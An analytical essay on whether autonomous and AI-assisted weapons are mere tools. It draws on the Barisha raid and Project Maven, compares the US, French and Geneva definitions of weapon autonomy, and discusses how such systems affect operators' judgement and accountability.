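# Are Robotic Weapons Just Tools? Bounded, Reversible Autonomy and the Effect of Machines on Their Operators

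## What the two sides claim

Robotic weapons carry out some part of an attack by themselves, such as searching an area, recognising a vehicle, tracking it, steering towards it or choosing when to fire. Armed forces have used such machines for decades, mostly as guided missiles and as guns that protect ships, and in 2017 the US military began adding software that searches drone video for people and vehicles. Defenders of these weapons say they are tools like any other, because people set their limits and can take back control (the tool argument). Critics answer that this argument covers only the machine, and that people who work with such a machine judge and act differently and their control over it gets weaker (the feedback reply).

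### An attack in Syria

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that software detected a nearby vehicle that human watchers had missed. The software came from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in images and video. The ground commander then called in an attack, and helicopters hit a van carrying three men who, by the survivor's account, were on their way home from work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand.

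NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the last minute from a confidential military report. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where they had just been fighting. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove on for 165 metres. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. At 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react. The Pentagon held that the men were enemy fighters who had ignored a warning. NPR's account says that troops saw the van and does not mention Maven. The software's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, so the sourcing for it is thin.

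A defender of the tool argument would say that the ground commander controlled this attack. Maven picked out a vehicle but did not fire or give any orders, and NPR traces the belief that the van was hostile to a split-second assessment by troops. If that assessment was wrong, the error was not a new kind. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, told NPR that over twenty years US forces had killed many civilians they mistook for a threat.

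A critic would argue that the van might have passed unnoticed without the detection, and that a commander who learns of a vehicle from a system built to find enemies may be suspicious of it from the start. Nothing public shows that the detection affected the commander at Barisha this way. If it did, the commander's approval was a weaker safeguard than it seems.

### Where the line between weapon types runs

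Maven is a target-recommendation system, software that proposes people or objects to attack and leaves approval to a human. The helicopters had crews. So no autonomous weapon was used at Barisha, at least by the definitions that most of the debate uses. Those definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

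Under the directive's 2023 wording, a weapon is autonomous if "once activated" it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 revision changed "human operator" in the 2012 text to "operator" but otherwise kept the definition of an autonomous weapon (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

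Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on whether the weapon or a person selects the target. A missile that navigates, tracks and homes in by itself is still semi-autonomous if a person chose what it should hit. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it throughout and can override it. This surprises people who assume that a veto is enough to make a weapon non-autonomous.

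The limits of the phrase "specific target groups" are unclear. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at such a formation twenty minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group, although a human did select the group and nobody has changed the order.

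A second set of terms describes where the human is in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort.

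With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. The Phalanx works this way in its automatic mode. It is a large Gatling gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980 to shoot down missiles and aircraft close to a ship. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a sailor normally controls the gun directly. When more threats come in than a human can track, the sailor switches it to automatic mode, and it engages them faster than a person could.

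A human out of the loop can do neither. The Israeli Harpy, a drone in service since the early 1990s, flies over an area, detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them without a person choosing each one.

These labels describe how people use a machine more than what it can do, since a switch or an order can move the same hardware from one category to another. Just Security notes that Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", although in the field a person reportedly approves each attack. The Aegis air-defence system on American warships normally waits for human authorisation, but Dumouchel (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a "casualty" mode in which the system acts on its own because the operator is presumed incapacitated.

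### The tool argument, step by step

1. The machine sets no aims of its own.
2. It acts only inside limits that people fixed beforehand: a task, a kind of target, a place, a period of time.
3. People can stop it, cancel its task or take the task back.
4. So people should judge it as they judge any other weapon, by whether its users can use it lawfully and effectively.

Writers on the subject call the second premise bounded autonomy and the third reversibility. Dumouchel, a philosopher who is not enthusiastic about these weapons, gives perhaps the clearest defence of the first. He argues that a weapon's autonomy consists only of what its maker specified, such as tracking incoming missiles or finding radars, whereas an animal's autonomy serves its own survival and nobody defined it in advance. If the weapon does anything else, it has malfunctioned. On this view, "autonomous" is a misleading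 word because the machine keeps to its given purpose more closely than any soldier would.

Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, argues for the conclusion with a deliberately awkward example. A pilot fires a future air-to-air missile where jamming has cut all communication. The missile turns on its seeker, uses an image-recognition program to look for a target, and destroys what it finds. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Yet a commander authorised the use of force and a pilot decided to fire, just as with the radar-guided missiles that air forces already carry, and Horowitz sees the smarter seeker as the difference.

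The argument's third premise, reversibility, does not hold in this example, at least once the missile has left the aircraft. Horowitz can accept that, since no one can recall a shell or a bullet either, but the argument then depends more on the judgement people made before firing and the limits they set. This seems reasonable for a missile in flight for a minute, but the ability to call off the weapon matters much more when a drone circles for hours while civilians move in and out of the area. A defender who gives up reversibility in that case gives up much of what made the argument reassuring.

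The argument allows that some of these weapons are more acceptable than others. Horowitz thinks it is far easier to show that software can reliably recognise ships or aircraft than that it can tell whether a particular person is a combatant, and he expects that an autonomous tank would need close oversight and a narrow mission. The argument also does not require autonomous weapons to behave more morally than soldiers, since a weapon can be a tool without being better than its user. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, attribute that bolder claim to defenders of the weapons and dispute it.

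### The premise that critics attack

Critics can grant all three premises. They dispute an unstated one, that the person who sets the limits and holds the veto judges as well with the machine as without it. The conclusion does not follow without that premise, because a stop button gives control only to someone who notices when to press it, and limits are only as good as the understanding of the person who set them.

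Dumouchel calls these weapons tools and also argues, in the same article, that they move decisions up the chain of command, because senior officers can watch a distant operation and intervene directly, without going through subordinates who might object. He thinks having a human in the loop makes little difference to this.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has made the point more concrete. Their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems largely performed as programmed but the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. Because this complaint does not allege a malfunction, it would stand even if every premise about the machine were true.

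The two sides differ over how much a human's final decision is worth, a question that public argument tends to overlook. After a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 157 people by a UN mission's count, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* instead emphasized the human role, citing former military leaders who said that planners would have selected the Revolutionary Guard complex there in advance, while AI helps mostly with unknown or moving targets. In October 2026 the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then. Even if Petraeus is right, that would not settle the dispute, because both sides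 expect a human to have made the final decision.

Critics say human oversight might lose value in several ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Another is deskilling, in which people who leave a task to a machine gradually lose the ability to do it, and with that the ability to see when the machine does it badly. Each party can also deny responsibility. The commentator Brian Hudson says the supplier can say it only provides a platform, the Pentagon can say software only supports decisions, and the operator can say "the data arrived already ranked".

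Some simple arithmetic makes the disagreement more exact. Let software propose *N* targets, of which a share *e* are wrong, and let the human reviewer catch a share *c* of the wrong ones. The number of wrong attacks that go ahead is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

The tool argument treats *c* as a fact about the reviewer. Critics say that *c* also depends on the machine, including how fast it works, how often it has been right before and how it presents its results. In an invented example, a machine proposes 100 attacks, 10% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, leaving 2 wrong attacks. If the pace rises to 1,000 proposals and the catch rate falls to 50%, 50 wrong attacks get through. The higher volume alone would produce 20, and weaker review adds the other 30. But if better software also cuts the error rate to 2%, only 10 wrong attacks get through per 1,000 proposals, a lower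 rate than at the start. Human control has then weakened while the attacks have become more accurate, so neither can be inferred from the other alone.

### Three strengths of the reply

"Machines change their users" can mean any of three things, and people on both sides move between them without saying so:

1. Machines influence the people who operate them.
2. This influence weaken​s human control.
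3. It weakens control so far that the tool argument fails.

Researchers can easily test for influence by giving comparable operators the same cases with and without the machine's advice and comparing their decisions. Defenders can concede this influence without weakening their position, since maps and binoculars influence soldiers too, and the influence may be for the better. Lawfare's review of Manson's book describes a live raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. The same review says that Maven's detections at that stage were wrong more than half the time, so the benefit depended on users who could tell good detections from bad ones.

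To show that operators' control weakens, a study needs cases in which the machine is wrong and the researcher knows it. Approval rates alone prove little, because an officer who accepts 99 proposals in 100 may be rubber-stamping them or may have excellent software. Better evidence would be how many planted errors operators catch with and without the machine, whether they can take over when it fails, and whether their own skill declines after months of relying on it. Accident inquiries can reconstruct a single failure in detail but can't show how often such failures happen. Reports from wars can show how little time reviewers had, but they seldom establish what each target was. Surveys record what officers believe about their own judgement, and automation bias might distort those beliefs.

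To show that the tool argument fails, critics must also compare robotic weapons with ordinary ones, because its conclusion includes the phrase "like any other weapon", and people using other weapons also get tired, frightened and hurried. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that before Maven, as many as five people would stare at drone video all day and still miss a lot. Critics therefore have to show that control falls below what armies accept with ordinary weapons, and that training, better displays or a slower pace would not restore it. If such remedies work, the tool argument still holds, with conditions. It is harder to defend when speed and volume are what weaken control, because armies often buy the system for those qualities, and slowing it down to give reviewers time would remove the reason for having it.

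Even good measurements would leave open how much control is enough. "Meaningful human control" is a disputed term for how far people must understand and influence an attack. The US government rejects the term because, Horowitz says, it implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet. The government's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition either; in 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the right level varies with the circumstances. If an experiment found that reviewers catch half of a machine's errors, neither phrase would determine whether that rate is acceptable.

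## How policy and law defend the tool argument

Governments that want robotic weapons have had to turn the tool argument into rules that officers and engineers can follow. In January 2020 the French minister of the armed forces asked the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the ministry, for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. The committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (French Ministry of the Armed Forces, 2021) accepts the tool argument for one class of weapon and rejects it for another.

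The committee starts from the premise that a machine does not define its own rules. It writes that autonomy relies on automation, which relies on software, which relies on people. Those people write the machine's rules, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". The committee is also wary of describing weapons with words such as "autonomous" and "intelligent", because they make a machine sound like a person.

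The quoted clause makes the chain less reassuring. If people can write a rule that lets a machine set other rules aside, then tracing a program to its human authors does not show that the machine will stay within any limits. A weapon that redraws its own target list would have human authors, just as a thermostat does. The committee therefore also distinguishes between two classes of lethal weapon, rather than relying on the chain alone.

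### Full and partial autonomy

The committee defines a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change the rules it operates under and may therefore depart from the task its commanders gave it. Its software may act without the command assessing the situation. Commanders may let a partially autonomous weapon identify, classify, intercept and engage targets once they have assessed the situation, provided they set limits of time and space and other conditions. But it cannot initiate lethal action that would change the scope of its task.

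The committee endorses France's earlier decision to renounce fully autonomous weapons. It argues that such weapons would break the chain of command and give no assurance that an attack complies with the law of war. It also appeals to military honour and to a French constitutional principle that the state must be free to direct its own armed forces. It thinks research should continue, partly so that France can defend itself if an enemy uses fully autonomous weapons.

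Under the Pentagon's directive, autonomy depends on who selects the target, whereas the French committee considers whether the machine can change its task. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radar transmitters, is autonomous by the American definition. By the French wording, a similar drone could count as partially autonomous if a commander fixed its area, time and kind of target and the drone could not change them. The French renunciation therefore covers fewer weapons than most readers would expect from the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons".

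The committee does hold that the difference between the two classes cannot depend only on people using a weapon properly, and it asks for safeguards such as technical certification and designs that prevent misuse. American practice can be looser, since only "doctrine and policy" keep some weapons semi-autonomous, according to Just Security. A commander under pressure can change a policy overnight, but a software lock is harder to remove, even though someone usually has the access to do it.

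### Fencing in a mission

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a partially autonomous drone to destroy artillery in one valley between two and four in the afternoon. Under the committee's guidelines, the command must define an "employment framework" before launch, setting out the target, the limits of space and time, other constraints and the rules of engagement. The drone must be unable to leave this framework unless the chain of command intervenes. If guns turn up in the next valley, it may not go after them. It also may not give a second drone a mission that departs from the framework without prior approval from the chain of command.

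Only the chain of command may change the targets or cancel the mission. Even in an emergency, officers must explicitly validate any new framework. The committee also asks for mechanisms that keep the weapon under human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary". The words "if necessary" could permit a weapon that nobody can switch off in flight. Even with authority to cancel a mission, commanders cannot stop an attack if their order does not reach the drone before it fires.

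Some of these limits are much easier to build than others. A clock can enforce the time limit, and a navigation system can enforce the edge of the valley as long as nobody jams or deceives it. The limit on targets is harder to enforce because it depends on the drone's software recognizing artillery. If the software mistakes a tractor and trailer for a towed gun, the drone attacks the wrong thing without changing any rule or leaving the valley. Bounded autonomy in the committee's sense therefore restricts where and when a weapon can strike more than what it will hit.

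A defender can reply that testing shows how often the software makes this mistake, so a commander who knows the rate can decide where the drone is safe to use. In a desert with no farms, a drone that confuses tractors with guns may do little harm. That is a fair answer, but it makes the defense depend less on the limits themselves and more on the commander's knowledge of the machine and the valley.

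### The risks the committee concedes

The committee lists performance, pertinence, precision, protection and permanence as benefits, which it says must be weighed against risks that are "equally very real". The risks of use it lists include altered judgement, distance from the fighting, faster action that may lead to escalation, and a temptation to overuse the weapons because they keep French soldiers out of danger. It also warns that operators may be unable to understand or manage the systems, that responsibility may become unclear, and that both the public and the armed forces may come to doubt whether operations are legitimate.

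The core of the feedback reply is altered judgement, which the committee names as a real risk even though it supports partially autonomous weapons. To manage it, the committee says developers and commanders should systematically assess the risk of altered human control during research, design and use. It also says that everyone from strategic leaders to operators should prepare continuously, and that reports of how the weapons perform in operations should go back to the units and to the technical and legal authorities.

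Some of these risks are hard to eliminate because they come from features the army wants. The committee lists a faster pace of operations as a benefit and a faster pace of action as a risk. Similarly, the army wants weapons that spare soldiers, but commanders may then send those weapons on missions they would otherwise have refused. Training can make officers aware of this temptation but does not remove it.

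The 2021 opinion also excludes decision-support systems that are not lethal in themselves, even those that play a role in combat. The committee said that studying them together with weapons would bring no benefit. Target-recommendation software such as Maven would therefore probably fall outside the opinion, although the feedback reply applies to it at least as much as to a drone.

The committee returned to this kind of software in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' January 2025 *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, which covers military AI in general. It now wants every system that contains AI to be tested and approved for clearly defined uses, with these checks repeated as the system or its use changes. The committee also says that commanders should be able to raise or lower the level of automation as circumstances require, and that human decisions about using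 such systems must remain subordinate to the command's own assessment of the situation.

Several of the new guidelines concern the user more than the machine. Training should teach soldiers to recognise when an AI function is degraded, compromised or insufficient and a human must step in. Soldiers should also keep learning the fundamentals of their jobs so that they can fight without AI. The committee also asks for ergonomic studies under real operating conditions, including bad ones, and for research on the long-term effects of AI on organisations and human relationships.

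These amount to precautions against automation bias and deskilling. They are meant to protect *c*, the variable used in the first section for the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer catches. The request for research also suggests that the committee did not already know the long-term effects. The French position in 2025 is thus a conditional form of the tool argument, in which the weapon remains a tool if the army keeps its people able to use it as one.

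### Software as a form of control

Tim McFarland, an Australian legal scholar, gives defenders of robotic weapons a different argument, that software is itself a way for people to control a weapon. The people who write and configure a program decide in advance how the weapon will respond to what it encounters, and the weapon carries out that decision later. In his view, the choice is between a decision someone makes live and one someone encoded earlier, and people control the weapon in both cases.

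A pilot who sees a radar transmitter and fires at it decides on the spot. An engineer and a commander who set a drone to attack any transmitter with a certain signal inside a certain area make a similar decision hours earlier. Their decision may even be better, because they can work without fear or fatigue, run tests, and ask a lawyer, while the pilot may have only four seconds.

The pilot also knows what is happening now, unlike the people who encoded a decision in advance. An encoded decision covers only the situations they foresaw, and war produces many others. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which neither the United States nor Turkey has joined, obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A person about to fire can notice this, but if the decision was encoded, it may go unnoticed unless the program can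 detect the change or a person is still watching.

One response is to restrict how people use the weapon, so that less can change between the decision and the attack. These limits provide the control, so nobody has to supervise the weapon in real time. Diplomats have worked on this idea for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its Group of Governmental Experts negotiated over a draft known as the rolling text.

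The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, says that states should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements for a weapon operating autonomously. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone that blows itself up after forty minutes would meet the standard even if nobody could call it back. Delegates changed the draft before adopting a final report in September 2026, but this version shows how far control can depend on preset limits alone.

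Turkey stated this reading at the group's last session. According to an automatic, unofficial transcript published by the United Nations, its delegate said that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters a human had authorised beforehand. This is very close to McFarland's view, although Turkey was stating a negotiating position and did not want the text to lead to a binding treaty.

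How well such limits work depends on how fast the surroundings change. In ten minutes, little will change over open sea that could make the commander's decision wrong, but ten minutes may be far too long over a road where families are fleeing. So a commander who controls a weapon through limits has to know both the place and the weapon's program well. The December draft reflects this need. Under it, states should test weapons in realistic simulations and train operators to understand what a weapon can do and where it fails. States should also prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible".

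This makes an argument about the machine depend on its users as well. A commander who trusts a drone too much may set its limits too wide, and nobody reviews the individual attacks afterwards to catch the mistake. McFarland's argument shows that a weapon can be under human control while no human is watching, but not that the earlier human decision was a good one.

### Machines that learn

In the cases so far, the machine keeps the program people gave it. Dominique Lambert, a Belgian philosopher of science, worries about robots that learn or reprogram themselves, because they may escape the limits their makers set. If the program changes after people have approved it, the weapon no longer carries out quite the same earlier decision that McFarland's argument relies on.

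How serious this is depends on the kind of machine. With a remotely piloted drone, a person makes the choices as they come up. A traditional ship-defence gun in automatic mode follows rules that engineers wrote. An image-recognition program learns its rules from examples, but developers can stop the learning, test the finished program and deploy it unchanged. A machine that keeps learning during a mission, or rewrites its own program, may behave in ways that nobody tested.

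McFarland answers that people can constrain what a machine learns and validate the result. This is persuasive for a program that stops learning before deployment. Testers may not understand why it recognises a tank, but they can measure how often it does, much as an army can test a new explosive without fully understanding its chemistry. The comparison holds only while the tests resemble the battlefield, and an enemy who knows about the program will try to create conditions that the tests did not cover.

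Validation is much harder when a drone keeps learning during flight. Developers could allow some small adjustments and forbid other changes, for example by letting the drone learn to fly in a crosswind but not change what it recognizes as a target. But they cannot test each new version before it acts without interrupting the mission, so they have to rely almost entirely on these limits.

Written rules only partly address this. The French committee places weapons that can change their own operating rules in the class that France renounces. Yet in one guideline for partially autonomous weapons, it says only that the conditions for continuous learning during a mission "should be clearly specified", which assumes such learning may sometimes be acceptable. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention,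 including through real-time machine learning.

Much depends on the word "significantly" and on what counts as a parameter. Suppose a drone has orders to attack missile launchers and learns in flight that launchers often travel with a certain kind of fuel truck. It begins to treat the trucks as a sign of a launcher, and then attacks a truck under a tarpaulin. The order, the area and the time limit are unchanged, but the drone now applies the order to a different set of objects. A rule against changing parameters might not prohibit this, but a rule against any learning about targets during a mission would.

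The French definition also protects the tool argument in a way that deserves some suspicion. If any weapon that can leave its limits belongs by definition to the renounced class, then no weapon in the permitted class can ever escape its limits, and the argument's second premise is automatically true. In practice, an engineer has to tell before a war which class a weapon belongs to. This is fairly easy for a drone with fixed software and a mechanical fuse timer. It may not be possible with any confidence for a weapon that keeps learning, and the cautious course under the French rules would then be to treat the weapon as fully autonomous and give it up.

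### Who answers for a wrong attack

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that this kind of unpredictability makes it wrong to use autonomous weapons. He imagines one that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who is responsible. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and the more it acts by itself, the less its behaviour reflects their intentions. The machine chose the target, not the commander, but punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. In his view, fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

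Defenders of the tool argument reply that Sparrow should look for responsibility at the moment of launch. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it may behave unpredictably has chosen to risk other people's lives, and can be held responsible for that choice whatever the machine does next. Someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground is similarly responsible, even though the dog chooses whom to bite.

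Diplomats have taken this approach too. Under the December draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states must ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command. In 2021 the French committee asked for a formal chain of responsibility from a weapon's definition and design to its use. In 2025 it gave a longer list of people whose responsibilities need defining, including manufacturers, programmers, supervisors, decision-makers and the annotators who label training data.

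The reply works well when a commander was reckless. It is weaker when everyone behaved reasonably, the tests went well, and the weapon still killed people who were surrendering. A rule can make an officer answerable for those deaths without making the officer deserve blame. Ordinary weapons also produce such cases, for instance when a bomb's guidance fails because of a defect no inspection could have found. So Sparrow's gap separates robotic weapons from other tools only if such cases are much more common with them, or if so many people are involved that each can too easily blame another.

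### The American directive

American policy is close to McFarland's position. As Just Security explains, the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require an operator to control a weapon constantly. Those who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying one.

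The January 2023 version appears to still be in force, though perhaps not for long. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The government had published no new text by late September, according to Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), who relays a *Washington Post* investigation in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. No published replacement had come to light by early December.

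Congress has been working on rules of its own. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill meant to keep lethal force under human authority. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Panel approval does not make the rules law, but a statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can revise on the president's order.

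The directive has a gap similar to the one in the French opinion of 2021. It classifies weapon systems, but much of the new software is used before anyone fires. Just Security gives the example of "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for AI agents that would plan and carry out steps of an operation and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear how the directive would classify these agents. An army could comply with every rule about which weapons may select targets while software shapes most of what its officers see before they select one.

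Documents like these are good evidence of what a government has promised but poor evidence of what operators do. They establish which weapons an army says it will not use and who has authority to approve an attack, and an inquiry can hold an officer to them. But suppose two headquarters are under the same directive, and an officer in one studies each proposed target for ten minutes while an officer in the other spends twenty seconds. Both officers can say their level of judgement was appropriate, and only evidence about the officers themselves would distinguish the two cases.

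The same applies to the French guideline on recognising a failing AI function. It proves that the ministry's advisers consider the skill important, but researchers would have to measure how many soldiers have it after training and whether they still have it a year later. The absence of a rule also doesn't prove that crews are careless, since they may check a machine's output carefully without being told to.

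### The talks in Geneva

The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons finished its three-year mandate in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings since 2024. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reported that the group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September, according to the transcript of the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement of control and human judgment, and measures on risk and accountability.

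Before the adoption, the chair explained how the group understood its description. It classifies a system by what the system can do, and the group had considered and rejected proposals based on the purpose it was designed for. The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets", a phrase close to the American wording, means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. This does not fully settle the case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, but it makes it harder to argue that an order to hunt "enemy tanks" leaves the choice of targets to a human.

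The American, French and Geneva definitions sort the same machines differently. Applied to three invented drones, their wording seems to give these results:

| Drone | US directive | French opinion of 2021 | Geneva, on the chair's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts radar transmitters by itself, within an area and time that a commander set and it cannot change | Autonomous | Partially autonomous | Autonomous |
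| Could do the same, but its operators have authority to use it only on targets they select | Semi-autonomous | Partially autonomous | Autonomous |
| Selects its own targets and can change its own area or kind of target | Autonomous | Fully autonomous | Autonomous |

A government can thus truthfully say it uses no fully autonomous weapons even if another government would call some of its weapons autonomous. The most revealing case for the tool argument is the drone that operators hold back by policy. Its American category, unlike the Geneva description, depends on operators following their orders, which critics expect them to have trouble doing under pressure.

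The final text was weaker than many delegations wanted. *The Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed through deletions on the last day. According to IANS's summary of the report, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), they removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. By 谭's account, they also cut language on "predictable" and "reliable" operation and on ethical considerations. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Several of the deleted clauses resembled provisions of the Pentagon's own 2023 directive.

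This last detail suggests that the United States objected less to the content of such safeguards than to having them in an international text, although it was also revising the directive at the time. Russia openly told the preparatory committee that human control is important for complying with the law of war, but that states should decide for themselves what form it takes. If every state decides that for itself, outsiders can learn very little from a promise of human control. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and fundamental changes made at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the result as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

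The treaty's review conference in November did not start those negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

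*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account in Lex International's newsletter, describes how the wording changed on the final night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

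The existing law of war applies to all these weapons, as all sides in Geneva accept. But no new treaty sets the more specific limits on how long a weapon may search for targets, over what area, and how many attacks it may make. For now, such limits bind a state only where existing law already implies them or where the state has imposed them on its own forces.

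## Why critics say machines change their users

The limits a state sets for its own forces depend on the people who apply them, and critics of the tool argument say the weapons change those people. This criticism does not require a machine to ever break its limits. Dumouchel accepts that robotic weapons are tools confined to preset functions, but still argues that they have changed the armies that use them.

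### How a tool can change an army

Dumouchel begins with distance. Before bombers, an army had to fight its way deep into enemy territory to destroy something there. With them, by his account, NATO achieved the aims of its 1999 air campaign against Serbia without a NATO soldier setting foot on Serbian ground. Robotic weapons add to the distance. Crews in Nevada have flown drones over Yemen and Pakistan, and the operator who supervises a South Korean sentry robot on the border with the North does not need to be nearby. Critics of new weapons have said for centuries that people who kill from far away stop feeling anything for their victims. Dumouchel doubts this, since some drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress. He is more interested in how many other people become involved because of the distance.

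People have to arm and repair a drone, set its objectives and supply it with data. It also relies on satellites, radar, other aircraft and the people who run them. So the number of people involved in an attack grows as the weapon does more by itself. Dumouchel calls these people "absent warrior combatants" because they take part in combat without being there. Some of them work for private contractors. Even the last seconds of a drone strike take more than one person. The pilot pulls the trigger, and a sensor operator in the next seat holds the laser on the target while the missile comes down.

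Decisions move up the chain of command, so fewer people make them even though more take part. The links that carry video to the crew also carry it to headquarters. Dumouchel quotes the historian Thomas Mahnken, who wrote that this shared picture drew senior leaders into the details of operations and was sometimes "an irresistible temptation to micromanagement".

For this reason Dumouchel rejects Sparrow's idea of a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine's attack. When an American drone kills a militant commander in Pakistan, the US government announces the success and says it was responsible, but nobody can hold it to account. The Soviet Union could put the American spy-plane pilot Francis Gary Powers on trial in 1960, but Pakistan cannot try a drone and has little chance of trying a president. Dumouchel calls this an accountability gap. He adds that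 small special forces teams that can call on such weapons let governments fight "politically silent wars", in which few of their own soldiers die and which many citizens never hear about.

This mechanism changes the institution even if every operator judges as well as before, and it fits remotely piloted drones best. Senior officers can interfere only over a live link, so they cannot micromanage a weapon that searches for targets by itself where the enemy jams communications. The decision then passes to whoever set the weapon's limits, who may be quite junior. Dumouchel gives examples rather than counts, so his paper does not establish how much more often senior officers intervene than they did when pilots flew over the target.

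### What happens to the operator's judgement

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that weapons with AI change how their operators judge. She criticizes the instrumental view of technology, which holds that tools are neutral and that their users supply all the purposes and values. She finds it reasonable to say that a soldier controls a rifle, but she thinks the view fails for weapons with AI because the software has already sorted information about the world before the operator makes a choice.

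One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles. It aims to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews can by hand. The software presents a list of "objects of interest" and a person picks from it, which satisfies the Pentagon's directive. Schwarz asks what kind of choice this is when the person has seconds to make it and did not draw up the list.

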